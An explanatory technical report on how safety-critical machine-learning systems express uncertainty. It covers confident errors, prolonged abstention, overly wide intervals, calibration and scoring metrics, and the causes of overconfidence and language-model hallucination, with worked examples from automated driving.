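# Confident errors, repeated uncertainty and overly wide uncertainty bounds in safety-critical AI

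## What are the three failures, and how do they differ from an ordinary mistake?

Machine-learning systems help to drive cars, read medical scans and detect faults in machinery. A wrong output in these safety-critical tasks can injure someone, so the person or software receiving an output needs to know how far to trust it. Many systems therefore indicate their own certainty by giving a probability that the answer is right, giving an error range around a number, or refusing to answer. The field that produces and tests these signals is called uncertainty quantification. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes the field's aim as a model that is generally right and that signals high uncertainty "neither too often nor too seldom".

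An AI system can fail in how it expresses its certainty, as well as in the answer it gives. It can be highly confident in a wrong answer, repeatedly withhold an answer until it is too late to decide, or give an error range too wide to act on. This report groups these three failures for convenience, but engineers tend to encounter them among other faults. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), for example, lists unreliable confidence, non-answers and wrong size or location among the errors of neural networks in automated driving, along with the more familiar missed objects and false alarms.

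### One detector, three failures

Suppose a car is driving through a town at 50 km/h. Its cameras feed an obstacle detector, a neural network that processes ten images a second. For each object, the detector outputs a class, a confidence and a distance range, such as "pedestrian, 0.97, 38 to 42 metres". Planning software uses this output to decide whether to brake. The car covers about 14 metres a second, so it will reach a pedestrian 40 metres ahead in just under three seconds.

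An ordinary mistake would be "cyclist, 0.55, 38 to 42 metres". The class is wrong, but the low confidence gives the planner a reason to slow down, and the car would have to slow down for a cyclist anyway.

Now suppose the output is "plastic bag, 0.98", so the planner drives on. This is a confident error, a wrong output whose stated confidence is high enough for the system or its user to act on it.

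In another case, the detector outputs "pedestrian, 0.50", then "road sign, 0.45", then nothing usable, and continues like this for three seconds. Each abstention is defensible because the evidence in each image is weak, but continuing to abstain until the car can no longer stop in time is not. Repeated uncertainty is a run of abstentions or changing low-confidence outputs that continues past the time by which a person or system must decide.

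Finally, the output may be "pedestrian, 0.97, 5 to 120 metres". An uncertainty interval is a range said to contain the true value with a stated probability; for a classifier it can be a set of labels instead. This interval is correct because it contains the true distance, 40 metres, but it is useless for deciding whether to brake, since a pedestrian at 5 metres requires an emergency stop and one at 120 metres requires no action yet. Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value, and sharpness is how narrow the intervals are, whether or not they contain it. In an example from Rudner and Toner, a forecast of 82–88ºF expresses more uncertainty than one of 83–85ºF, even if both have the same 95% guarantee.

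Uncertainty bounds can also be too wide to be useful in classification. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) puts mathematical bounds on the class probabilities of handwritten digits. After 10,000 training images, the bounds were tight enough for a confident decision on some digits but still far too loose on many others. An older kind of bound, which accepts or rejects all predictions together, was too loose for any confident decision.

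An ordinary mistake is a false output, and of the three failures, only a confident error has to contain one. Repeated uncertainty and overly wide intervals can occur without any false output, so a test of accuracy on the answered images will not find them.

A mismatch does not always cause harm. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, separate whether an output is accurate from whether it is safe. A slightly wrong distance estimate may stay within what the braking system tolerates. Conversely, a lane-keeping function can locate a lane marking correctly, measure the distance to it accurately, and still steer the car into the neighbouring lane because roadworks have made that marking obsolete. Sämann and colleagues similarly distinguish an error of the network from a failure of the whole vehicle, such as unnecessary braking. Whether the error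 leads to a failure depends on the system around the network and on the situation.

### What a confidence of 0.9 promises

A system's confidence is the probability it assigns to an output being correct. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the outputs are actually correct. If the eye-scan classifier that Rudner and Toner use as their example is well calibrated, eight in ten of the retinas to which it assigns an 80% probability of disease should be diseased. A system is overconfident if fewer of its outputs are correct than its confidence implies, and underconfident if more are. Researchers summarize the gap with measures such as the expected calibration error.

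A detector can make confident errors without being overconfident. A perfectly calibrated detector that assigns 0.9 confidence to 1,000 outputs will be wrong on about 100 of them. If the planner acts on every output with confidence of 0.9 or higher, all of those mistakes are confident errors.

*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports the rate of confident errors for a model that answered 85.2% of 1,273 four-option biology questions correctly. Among its answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, 3.9% were wrong, or about one in 26. That rate is compatible with calibration, which permits one error in ten at a confidence of exactly 0.9. But a car that processed ten images a second at the same error rate would make a confident error every few seconds, if the errors were evenly spaced.

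Engineers therefore have to choose what counts as "high enough to act on" for the task. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht consider a detector much like the one in the car. They argue that, for safety purposes, a fault is either present or absent, and a continuous confidence value is only a tool for telling which. They also want engineers to list the faults by their consequences, with separate entries for "pedestrian mistaken for a car" and "car mistaken for a pedestrian", and for a heading wrong by less than 5 degrees and one wrong by less than 10.

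### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

Low confidence can have two different causes. Suppose fog covers the road and a pedestrian appears as a grey smudge twelve pixels high. The image does not contain enough information to tell a person from a post, and more training cannot add it, although a better sensor might. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Aravantinos and Schlicht attribute it to random effects in the world, objects that the sensors cannot see, and other road users whose behaviour is hard to model.

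Noise of this kind limits how low any classifier's error rate can go. This limit is called the task's Bayes error, and nobody knows its true value for real data. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating test cases from a fully specified random process, so the exact probability of each class is known and can be compared with the model's stated probability.

Suppose instead that the image is sharp and well lit, but the obstacle is a man on a unicycle with a ladder on his shoulder, and the training set held nothing like him. This is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge in the model that more examples would reduce. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) isolates it with a toy problem in which a developer trains ten small neural networks independently to compute the sine function. The sine of a number has no noise in it, so any disagreement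 among the networks must come from lack of knowledge, and its size measures the uncertainty. According to the same review, no theory establishes how much disagreement is too much, and low disagreement does not guarantee a right answer, since all ten networks may share the same error.

The distinction matters because the second kind can make the model's confidence unreliable. Classifiers tend to be least confident near the boundary between two classes and more confident further away. According to *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), this is reasonable where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary then runs where the classes really overlap. Where there are few or no examples, the boundary's position may depend entirely on assumptions built into the model, and distance from it means little. The unicyclist may land far from every boundary and receive a confidence of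 0.98. For rare combinations of features, the paper advises ignoring the confidence and always sending the case to a person.

### Counting what a monitor withholds

Abstention means withholding an output, or handing the case over, because confidence is too low. *A Physics-Informed Neuro-Fuzzy Framework for Quantum Error Attribution* (2026) treats rejection, selective classification and abstention as the same thing and credits the theory to Chow, who derived the best achievable trade-off between errors and rejections. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a selection function returns either the prediction or a reject symbol, depending on the prediction's uncertainty.

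Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues bring this into safety engineering in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*. A fail-controlled classifier is an ordinary classifier with a check that can suppress its output, so each output is correct, wrong or withheld. This design is appealing because engineers of critical systems have long experience with components that stop producing output, and much less protection against components whose output is plausible but wrong.

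An answer can be right or wrong, and the system can give it or withhold it, so there are four possible outcomes. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) already sorts outputs into these four groups. The table below shows them for the car's detector, using 1,000 hypothetical images and a classifier that is right 95% of the time. The Greek letters are the ones Zoppi and colleagues use for the corresponding probabilities.

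| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | 890 (α<sub>w</sub>) | 10 (ε<sub>w</sub>) | 900 |
| Withheld | 60 (φ<sub>c</sub>) | 40 (φ<sub>m</sub>) | 100 (φ) |
| Total | 950 (α) | 50 (ε) | 1,000 |

The check reduces the number of wrong classes the planner receives from 50 to 10, removing 40 / 50 = 80% of the errors. Among the outputs the planner receives, the error rate falls from 5% to 10 / 900, or 1.1%. However, 60 of the 100 withheld outputs were right (bottom left cell). If the images arrive evenly, availability, the share of operating time in which the system gives a usable output, drops to 90%.

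The check is rather good even though 60% of the outputs it withholds are correct. The other 40% are wrong, compared with only 5% if it withheld outputs at random. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so suppressing even a small share of them (60 of 950, or 6.3%) leads to more needless interventions than errors caught. The needless share grows as the classifier becomes more accurate. At 99% accuracy, a check that caught errors and suppressed correct outputs at the same rates would catch 8 errors and suppress about 63 correct outputs per 1,000, so almost nine in ten of its interventions would be needless.

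Measured results can be close to the invented ones. Zoppi and colleagues tested a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on records of network traffic, some of which contained types of attack absent from its training data. It misclassified 12.33% of the records. One check reduced this to 2.25% by withholding 24.45% of all outputs, but only 41% of the withheld outputs were wrong. A different check, which screens for unfamiliar inputs, did far better on data from a control system. It reduced the random forest's errors from 12.57% to 0.12%, and more than 99% of the outputs it withheld were wrong. About 12% of the control-system test records came from conditions outside the training data, and the check apparently caught nearly all of these and withheld few others.

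In the same experiments, two of the failures appeared under one rule, which withheld any output with a probability of 0.8 or less. The rule withheld 62% of a simple statistical model's outputs on the network traffic, which is repeated uncertainty. It withheld only 0.12% of the random forest's outputs on the same traffic, and the error rate fell only from 12.33% to 12.31%. Nearly all of the forest's mistakes therefore had a probability above 0.8, which makes them confident errors.

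For this reason Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, advise against writing a confidence threshold into a requirement. They would instead set limits on the two cells in the table's top row, with a maximum for the share of all inputs that the system gets wrong with confidence above the threshold (1% in the table) and a minimum for the share it gets right with confidence above the threshold (89%). Engineers then find a suitable threshold each time they train the model. On German traffic signs, some of the methods they review kept confident errors below 0.1% of inputs and confident correct answers above 80%. Henne, Schwaiger and Roscher compared methods on three common image datasets and found that two of the methods could considerably reduce the remaining confident errors with a moderate loss of performance.

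Both cells are necessary because a detector can easily satisfy either one alone. A detector that abstains on every image moves all 1,000 into the bottom row. It makes no errors, so it scores perfectly on the 80% measure above, but it gives the planner no information about the road. Bloomfield and colleagues call the result "a very safe, but very ineffective system". In the same way, an uncertainty interval of 0 to 500 metres is too wide to be useful, even though it will contain the distance of practically every obstacle the camera can see.

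The table also doesn't show which cases the system leaves unanswered. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a medical grading task in which about 70% of the test cases have grade 0. A policy that hands over every case from the rarer grades is highly accurate on the rest, but the paper counts it as poor for safety. The car's detector could do the same by answering only for parked cars and withholding its answer for every pedestrian.

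### What happens after an abstention

Withholding an output is only as safe as the fallback, which is whatever the wider system does next, such as stopping, switching to another sensor or calling a person.

Abstention suits railways well. A dead man's switch already stops the train when the driver lets go. Control equipment works on the same principle, as Zoppi and colleagues explain. Components exchange messages in regular cycles, and if one sends nothing for many cycles, the system treats it as faulty and goes to a safe state. A classifier that gives no output when it is uncertain fits this arrangement with little change, though stopping causes delays. In hospitals the fallback is usually a person. If a model cannot determine whether a tumour is benign, it can pass the scan to a radiologist, who normally has more than three seconds to assess it.

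Zoppi and colleagues expect an omission by a pedestrian detector to trigger emergency braking, but a car cannot safely brake for every omission. The 1,000 images in the table amount to 100 seconds of driving, and the check suppressed 60 correct outputs in that time. A car that braked for each of them would brake needlessly every 1.7 seconds on average, which is dangerous on a busy road. The planner therefore has to let some omissions pass and wait for the next image. For traffic signs, that is acceptable as long as a correct reading arrives early enough to brake or steer. The table doesn't show whether it will, because it counts omissions without regard to their order. If 100 withheld images are spread over the drive, each delays the planner by a tenth of a second, but 100 in a row leave the car without a usable detection for ten seconds, or about 140 metres.

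An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so when a component gives no output, the rest of the system has to carry on without it. That requires a second source of the same information or a manoeuvre that is safe without it, and enough time for the crew or the software to use either one. In flight, losing the 60 correct outputs in the bottom left cell is more than a loss of efficiency, because the landing may have depended on any one of them.

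## How can one tell whether a system's stated confidence is right and useful?

Nobody can check a single confidence value, because predictions with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.9 are still wrong one time in ten, and the true probability is unknown for real data. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) describes the same difficulty for systems that predict numbers, and says it is part of the reason few safety-critical applications use uncertainty estimates.

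Engineers judge confidence over many outputs. They check whether the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies and whether those probabilities separate right outputs from wrong ones. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is correct. The tester sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, often ten bins of width 0.1, and plots the share of correct outputs in each bin against the bin's confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

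Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, drew this diagram for five ways of obtaining a confidence from an image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, stayed close to the diagonal. The ordinary output probabilities of a single network were often too high. Learned confidence, which trains the network to estimate its own chance of being right, erred in the other direction, giving low values to many correct outputs.

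The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, and researchers use it for image classifiers and language models alike. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n<sub>b</sub> / N) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total number of outputs. Suppose the car's detector produces 1,000 outputs. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 90% of those are correct. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.70, and 75% of those are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05.

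ECE does not show the direction of the gaps. This detector is overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.70, but a detector that was overconfident by 0.05 in both bins would have the same ECE. The direction matters to a planner that acts on every output above 0.9. The stated confidence implies 30 errors among the 600 outputs at 0.95, but there are 60. At 0.70, the underconfidence only makes the planner more hesitant than necessary.

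The ECE also depends on the bins. If the tester puts all 1,000 outputs into one bin, the average confidence is 0.85, the accuracy is 84%, and the ECE drops to 0.01 because the two gaps nearly cancel. Very narrow bins can inflate the ECE instead. If the confidences differed slightly and every output had its own bin, the accuracy in each bin would be either 0 or 100%, and the ECE would be about 0.24. Two published values are therefore comparable only if the testers binned their outputs the same way.

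Testers of an object detector also have to decide what counts as a correct detection. The usual test is how much the predicted box overlaps the true one, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a box 41% too large in both dimensions scores about 0.5, as does a box of the right size displaced by 18% in both dimensions. If testers lower the required overlap, more detections count as correct and the detector looks less overconfident, even though its outputs have not changed.

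### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A scoring rule avoids bins by giving each output a penalty based on the stated probability and what turned out to be true. The system's score is the average penalty, so lower is better.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the output was correct and 0 if it was wrong. At a stated probability of 0.95, the penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025 for a correct output and 0.95² = 0.9025 for a wrong one. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the penalty in the same example is 0.05 for the correct output and 3.0 for the wrong one.

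Both scores are proper. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) calls a scoring rule proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the distribution from which the outcomes come. The rule is strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), such rules have been used as a systematic way to assess forecasts since the 1970s, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology.

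For the Brier score, a short calculation shows why honesty pays. Suppose a forecaster believes that an output is correct with probability q, and states p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the term before it is zero only if p = q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5, and 0.30 for stating 1.0.

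Some plausible scores reward overstated confidence. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, rather than the square of that difference. The average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1.0. A developer who used this penalty would train a network to claim certainty.

The two proper scores, Brier and logarithmic, differ most on confident errors. A wrong output with a stated probability of 0.999 receives a Brier penalty of almost 1, the maximum. Its logarithmic penalty is 6.9, and this penalty grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 1. A severe penalty is attractive where confident errors are dangerous, but a single output can then dominate the average of thousands. Gneiting and colleagues consider this lack of robustness a drawback of the logarithmic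 score.

On the 1,000 outputs above, the detector's Brier score is 0.1315. A Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, which reflects how well the confidence values separate right outputs from wrong ones. Here the calibration part is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.05² = 0.0025. The other 0.129, almost all of the score, would remain even if the detector were perfectly calibrated and stated exactly 0.90 and 0.75.

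### Perfectly calibrated and useless

Suppose a different program assigns a confidence of 0.84 to each of the same 1,000 outputs, because 84% of them are correct. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless to the planner, which cannot pick out the doubtful outputs and can only act on all of them or none. The table compares this program with the original detector and with a recalibrated version of the detector that assigns confidences of 0.90 and 0.75.

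| | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Wrong among the 600 most confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.95 and 0.70) | 0.05 | 0.1315 | 0.435 | 60 |
| Recalibrated (0.90 and 0.75) | 0 | 0.1290 | 0.420 | 60 |
| Constant (0.84) | 0 | 0.1344 | 0.440 | 96 on average, picked at random |

The constant program has a better ECE than the original detector but does worst on both proper scores, though by a small margin. A Brier score means little by itself. If pedestrians appeared in 2% of images, a program that ignored the camera and always gave "pedestrian" a probability of 0.02 would have a Brier score of 0.0196, which looks excellent. Testers should therefore compare a system's Brier score with that of a base-rate forecast like this one.

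Ranges can also contain the outcome as often as claimed and still be less informative than they could be. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts in which a random number represented the current state of the weather and the outcome varied around it. An ideal forecaster knew the state each time, while a "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% of the time and the climatological forecaster's 90.7%, but the ideal intervals were 3.29 units wide on average and the climatological ones 4.65.

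The difference is sharpness, meaning how narrow the ranges are. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Without that condition, any system could make its forecasts sharper by narrowing its ranges, regardless of how often outcomes fell outside them.

Forecasters check numerical predictions with a counterpart to the reliability diagram. For each case, they note where the true value fell within the predicted distribution, for instance at its 30% point, and draw a histogram of these positions. If the forecasts are right, the histogram is flat. A hump in the middle suggests that the ranges are too wide, and a U shape often means that they are too narrow. In the simulation, the histogram was practically flat for the climatological forecaster too. It was just as flat for a forecaster who chose at random among three faulty forecasts,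 one too high, one too low and one too spread out. Each of this forecaster's forecasts was wrong, but the faults balanced out over the 10,000 cases.

On real data too, a crude method's intervals can contain the true value about as often as those of more elaborate models. Gneiting and colleagues also compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the north-western United States. The crudest method added the 19 most recent errors to the latest measurement. Its 90% intervals contained the true speed 89.2% of the time, compared with 90.4% and 88.4% for the two more elaborate statistical models.

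### Scoring a range

The interval score combines width and misses in one number. For a range from l to u and a true value x, it is the width u − l, plus a penalty if x lies outside:

score = (u − l) + (2 / α) × (distance from x to the nearest end of the range, if x is outside)

Here α is the share of misses the stated level allows. At the 90% level α is 0.1, so each metre by which the true value falls outside the range adds 20 to the score. The table shows the scores of two ranges for the pedestrian ahead of the car, and again lower is better.

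| True distance | Range of 38 to 42 m | Range of 10 to 70 m |
|---|---|---|
| 41 m | 4 | 60 |
| 45 m | 4 + 20 × 3 = 64 | 60 |

The narrow range does far better than the wide one when both contain the true distance, but slightly worse when it misses by three metres, even though the wide range is almost useless for braking.

The factor of 20 makes the score proper. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end by one centimetre. The range becomes a centimetre wider in every case, but the penalty shrinks by 20 centimetres whenever the true value lies beyond the upper end. The change therefore improves the average score as long as the true value lies beyond that end more than one time in 20. The best upper end is the one that the true value exceeds 5% of the time, and by the same reasoning, the true value falls below the best lower end 5% of the time. Together they leave out 10% of cases, as a 90%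 interval should.

A range can have a good average score but poor coverage. If the four-metre range contained the true distance in half of all cases and missed by three metres in the other half, it would average 34, much better than the 60-metre range, but its coverage would be 50% instead of the stated 90%. Testers should therefore report coverage and width alongside the score. Conformal prediction, a method of constructing ranges, can ensure the stated coverage under certain assumptions, but testers still need to check the width.

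The score also penalises misses at both ends of the range equally. A pedestrian at 35 metres and one at 45 metres are each three metres outside the range of 38 to 42, so both cases score 64. For braking, the error is dangerous when the pedestrian is closer than stated. An engineer who cares about the difference has to count misses at the near end separately.

### Separating right outputs from wrong ones

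A planner that acts only on outputs above a confidence threshold needs correct outputs to fall above it and wrong ones below it. Henne and colleagues measure this with two rates. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs that produce confident errors, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share that produce confident correct outputs. Bloomfield and colleagues would limit both quantities in a safety requirement. For the 1,000 outputs described above, a threshold of 0.9 gives a remaining error rate of 6% and a remaining accuracy rate of 54%, and the system withholds the other 40% of outputs.

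Both rates change with the threshold, so Henne and colleagues moved it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005 and plotted the rates against each other. On CIFAR-10, the best method could reduce the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% if the user accepted a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. The system would withhold the other 23% of its outputs. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, the error rate could fall from 0.3% to below 0.1% with little loss.

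The ensemble did best on all three of their datasets. Learned confidence was a strong second on CIFAR-10 despite its poor calibration. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that its values are lower overall but still well separated, so a threshold of 0.7 for learned confidence works roughly like a threshold of 0.9 for the ensemble. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Henne and colleagues ran learned confidence on a larger network than the other methods, but it is still good evidence that a confidence can be numerically wrong and useful in practice.

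Researchers who study abstention usually draw a risk-coverage curve instead. "Coverage" here means the share of inputs that the system answers, not interval coverage. The tester accepts outputs in order of confidence, starting with the most confident, and plots the error rate among the accepted outputs against the share accepted. The example detector has an error rate of 10% when it answers 60% of inputs and 16% when it answers all of them. The two remaining rates contain the same information in a different form, since 6 / (6 + 54) is also 10%.

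A perfect ranking would put every correct output ahead of every wrong one. The example detector would then make no errors until it answered more than 84% of inputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* measures how far real classifiers fall short of this ideal curve. It attributes the gap to five sources and concludes that calibration alone cannot repair errors in the ranking. In the table above, for example, recalibration reduced the ECE to zero but left 60 errors among the 600 most confident outputs.

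Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) write in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that it does not affect the ranking of confidences. This is strictly true only for two classes. With more classes, scaling can change the ranking, because the new confidence also depends on how the network spreads the remaining probability over the other classes. Even then, the method is not designed to improve the ranking.

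When errors are rare, a system can score well on ranking correct outputs above wrong ones by confidence and still be poor at picking out its errors. Corbière and colleagues tested a small network on handwritten digits, using its ordinary output probabilities as confidence. A randomly chosen correct output had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 97% of the time, but when they used low confidence to pick out errors, the average precision was only about 38%. Most low-confidence outputs can be correct simply because there are so many more correct outputs than wrong ones.

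Another common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages over every possible threshold, including those that no operator would choose. A low error rate when answering only 30% of inputs doesn't help a system that must answer 95%. Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero (2026), in *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications*, object to current evaluations in radiation oncology on these grounds. A clinic has to decide which computer-drawn outlines a clinician should correct, and a general comparison of methods leaves out the threshold for that decision. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does and how much time each needless check takes.

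### Rare cases and runs of errors

All of these measures are averages over a test set, so they can look good even when the system does badly on a small group of cases where errors are dangerous. Fraunhofer IKS's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* gives the hypothetical example of a network that recognises pedestrians with 99% accuracy. The 1% it gets wrong might be spread across all pedestrians, or might be mostly people in wheelchairs.

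Calibration measured over all outputs can also hide overconfidence in a subgroup. Suppose a detector gives 10,000 outputs a confidence of 0.95 and 9,500 of them are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. If 100 of those outputs concern pedestrians in dark clothing at night and only 60 of these are correct, the detector makes 40 confident errors on them, where its stated confidence implies five. The overall figure doesn't reveal this because accuracy on the other 9,900 outputs is 95.4%, which offsets the extra errors.

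Gneiting and colleagues define a stricter standard, complete calibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated in every subsequence of cases as well as overall. No finite test can establish this, because there are far too many ways to select a group. Engineers have to name the groups that matter in advance and test each one, and the rarest groups have the least data. If a system's true accuracy on night-time pedestrians is 95%, a tester with 20 cases would see three or more errors about one time in 13 by luck. A sample of 20 therefore gives equally weak evidence whether three errors suggest overconfidence or one error suggests calibration.

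Like the earlier count of withheld images, these measures don't depend on the order of the images, so shuffling the images of a drive would not change the ECE, the Brier score or the risk-coverage curve. Suppose each pedestrian is in view for three seconds, or 30 images, and the detector misses 10% of all pedestrian images. It might miss three scattered images of every pedestrian, which a tracker can bridge, or it might miss one pedestrian in ten in all 30 images and detect the others every time.

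Forecasters look for such runs by checking whether errors close together in time resemble each other. Gneiting and colleagues explain that when an ideal two-hour forecast is issued every hour, neighbouring errors may be related, but errors two or more hours apart should not be. If errors that far apart still resemble each other, the system is repeating its mistakes.

For cameras, Bloomfield and colleagues list object-tracking measures, which assess how well a tracker follows each object through a video. An object is "mostly tracked" if the tracker follows it for more than 80% of its time in view, and "mostly lost" if the tracker follows it for less than 20%. Other measures count the gaps in each track and the times the tracker mistakes one object for another. These measures distinguish the two detectors above, because the one with scattered misses keeps every pedestrian mostly tracked while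 the other loses one in ten. They do not record when a gap occurs. A half-second gap matters little when the pedestrian is 80 metres away, but at 15 metres it uses up almost half the time before the car arrives.

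## Why do AI systems give wrong answers with high confidence?

Standard training tends to make a classifier overconfident. For each training image, the network assigns a probability to every class, and the training software adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average logarithmic score, or log loss.

Because the logarithmic score is proper, minimising it produces probabilities that match the network's accuracy, but only on the images used to compute the score. A large network can eventually classify almost every training image correctly, so a confidence close to 1 is justified for those images. On new images the network makes more mistakes, but its confidence stays high.

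*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) traces the gap between confidence and accuracy to the later part of training. Once the network gives the correct class of an image a probability of 0.9, the image is already classified correctly, but further training can still reduce the penalty that training is meant to minimize. That penalty is 0.105 at a probability of 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. Training therefore keeps raising the network's confidence even when there is hardly anything left to correct.

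Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's log loss on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who keeps the version with the fewest errors therefore also gets worse probabilities. On the same photographs, the average confidence of a five-layer network designed in the 1990s closely matched its accuracy.

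Calibration also worsened when Guo and colleagues made their networks deeper or wider, or reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As they increased weight decay, calibration kept improving well after accuracy had peaked. They do not claim to have shown that any of these factors causes overconfidence.

Newer image classifiers only partly follow this pattern. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the most recent ones were among the best calibrated, especially those that do not use convolutions, the sliding filters used by earlier networks. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the difference, so they suspect that the architecture matters. Engineers therefore have to measure whether a large, accurate network is overconfident instead of assuming that it is.

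### Far from the training data

A different problem comes from the way many networks compute their scores. They use units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of these units is piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs fall into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class's score changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a fixed direction.

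Suppose an engineer takes an input and multiplies all its values by a larger and larger factor. Since there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the next grows steadily, unless the two scores happen to have exactly the same slope. With two classes, the network converts the gap into a confidence as follows:

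confidence = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−gap</sup>)

If the gap is 0.2 times the factor, the confidence is 0.73 at a factor of 5, 0.95 at 15 and 0.99995 at 50. With more classes, it also approaches 1 as the factor grows. The calculation doesn't use the true class, and an input at a factor of 50 may resemble nothing in the training set. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem because it only divides the gap by a constant. With a constant of 2, the confidence reaches 0.99995 at a factor of 100 instead of 50.

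The argument is about inputs with arbitrarily large values. A camera's pixel values have a maximum, so the argument can't be used to predict how often a car's detector will be confidently wrong about an unusual pedestrian. It still means that such a network's confidence can't serve as a general alarm for unfamiliar inputs.

### When conditions change

A system can also become overconfident without any change in its inputs or outputs. Suppose the car's detector learned from a city where 95% of the small pale shapes blowing or running across the road were plastic bags, and it gives "plastic bag" a confidence of 0.95. In a town where 30% of those shapes are small white dogs, the same images produce the same confidence, but only 70% of the outputs are correct. Nobody can detect this from the confidence values alone, so someone has to label images from the new town and count the errors.

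Fog, snow or a new camera can make images differ from the training data. In earlier generations of image classifiers, calibration worsened as test images became less like the training data. Minderer and colleagues found that this decline was less pronounced in recent architectures, but that doesn't guarantee good calibration on any particular road.

Corrections to a system's confidence can fail in the same way. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked small language models whether their own answers were correct and used the probability of a "yes" as their confidence. Moon then fitted a correction to this confidence and had a program withhold every answer below a threshold. When Moon fitted the correction on the test questions themselves, the program clearly did better at a threshold of 0.5 than offering the model the option to abstain. But when Moon fitted it on one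 set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the program did worse than offering that option at a threshold of 0.75. Both sets contained short factual questions, so a modest change of data undid the benefit.

### Why language models guess

A language model can express certainty with a number or through its phrasing. "His birthday is 7 March" sounds certain even if the model gave that date a probability of one in a hundred. Researchers call a plausible but false statement of this kind a hallucination.

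In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain confident false statements in two stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They prove that generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones. Roughly, the rate of false statements is at least twice the error rate in telling the two apart.

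Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn, so it can't infer a birthday that is missing from its training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the text gives an estimate of how many are missing. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about as high as that share. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

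Such a model's probabilities can still be well calibrated, as they are when it has no information about a birthday and gives each of 365 dates an equal probability. But when it has to produce a sentence, it picks one date, and the reader cannot tell from the sentence that the other 364 were just as likely.

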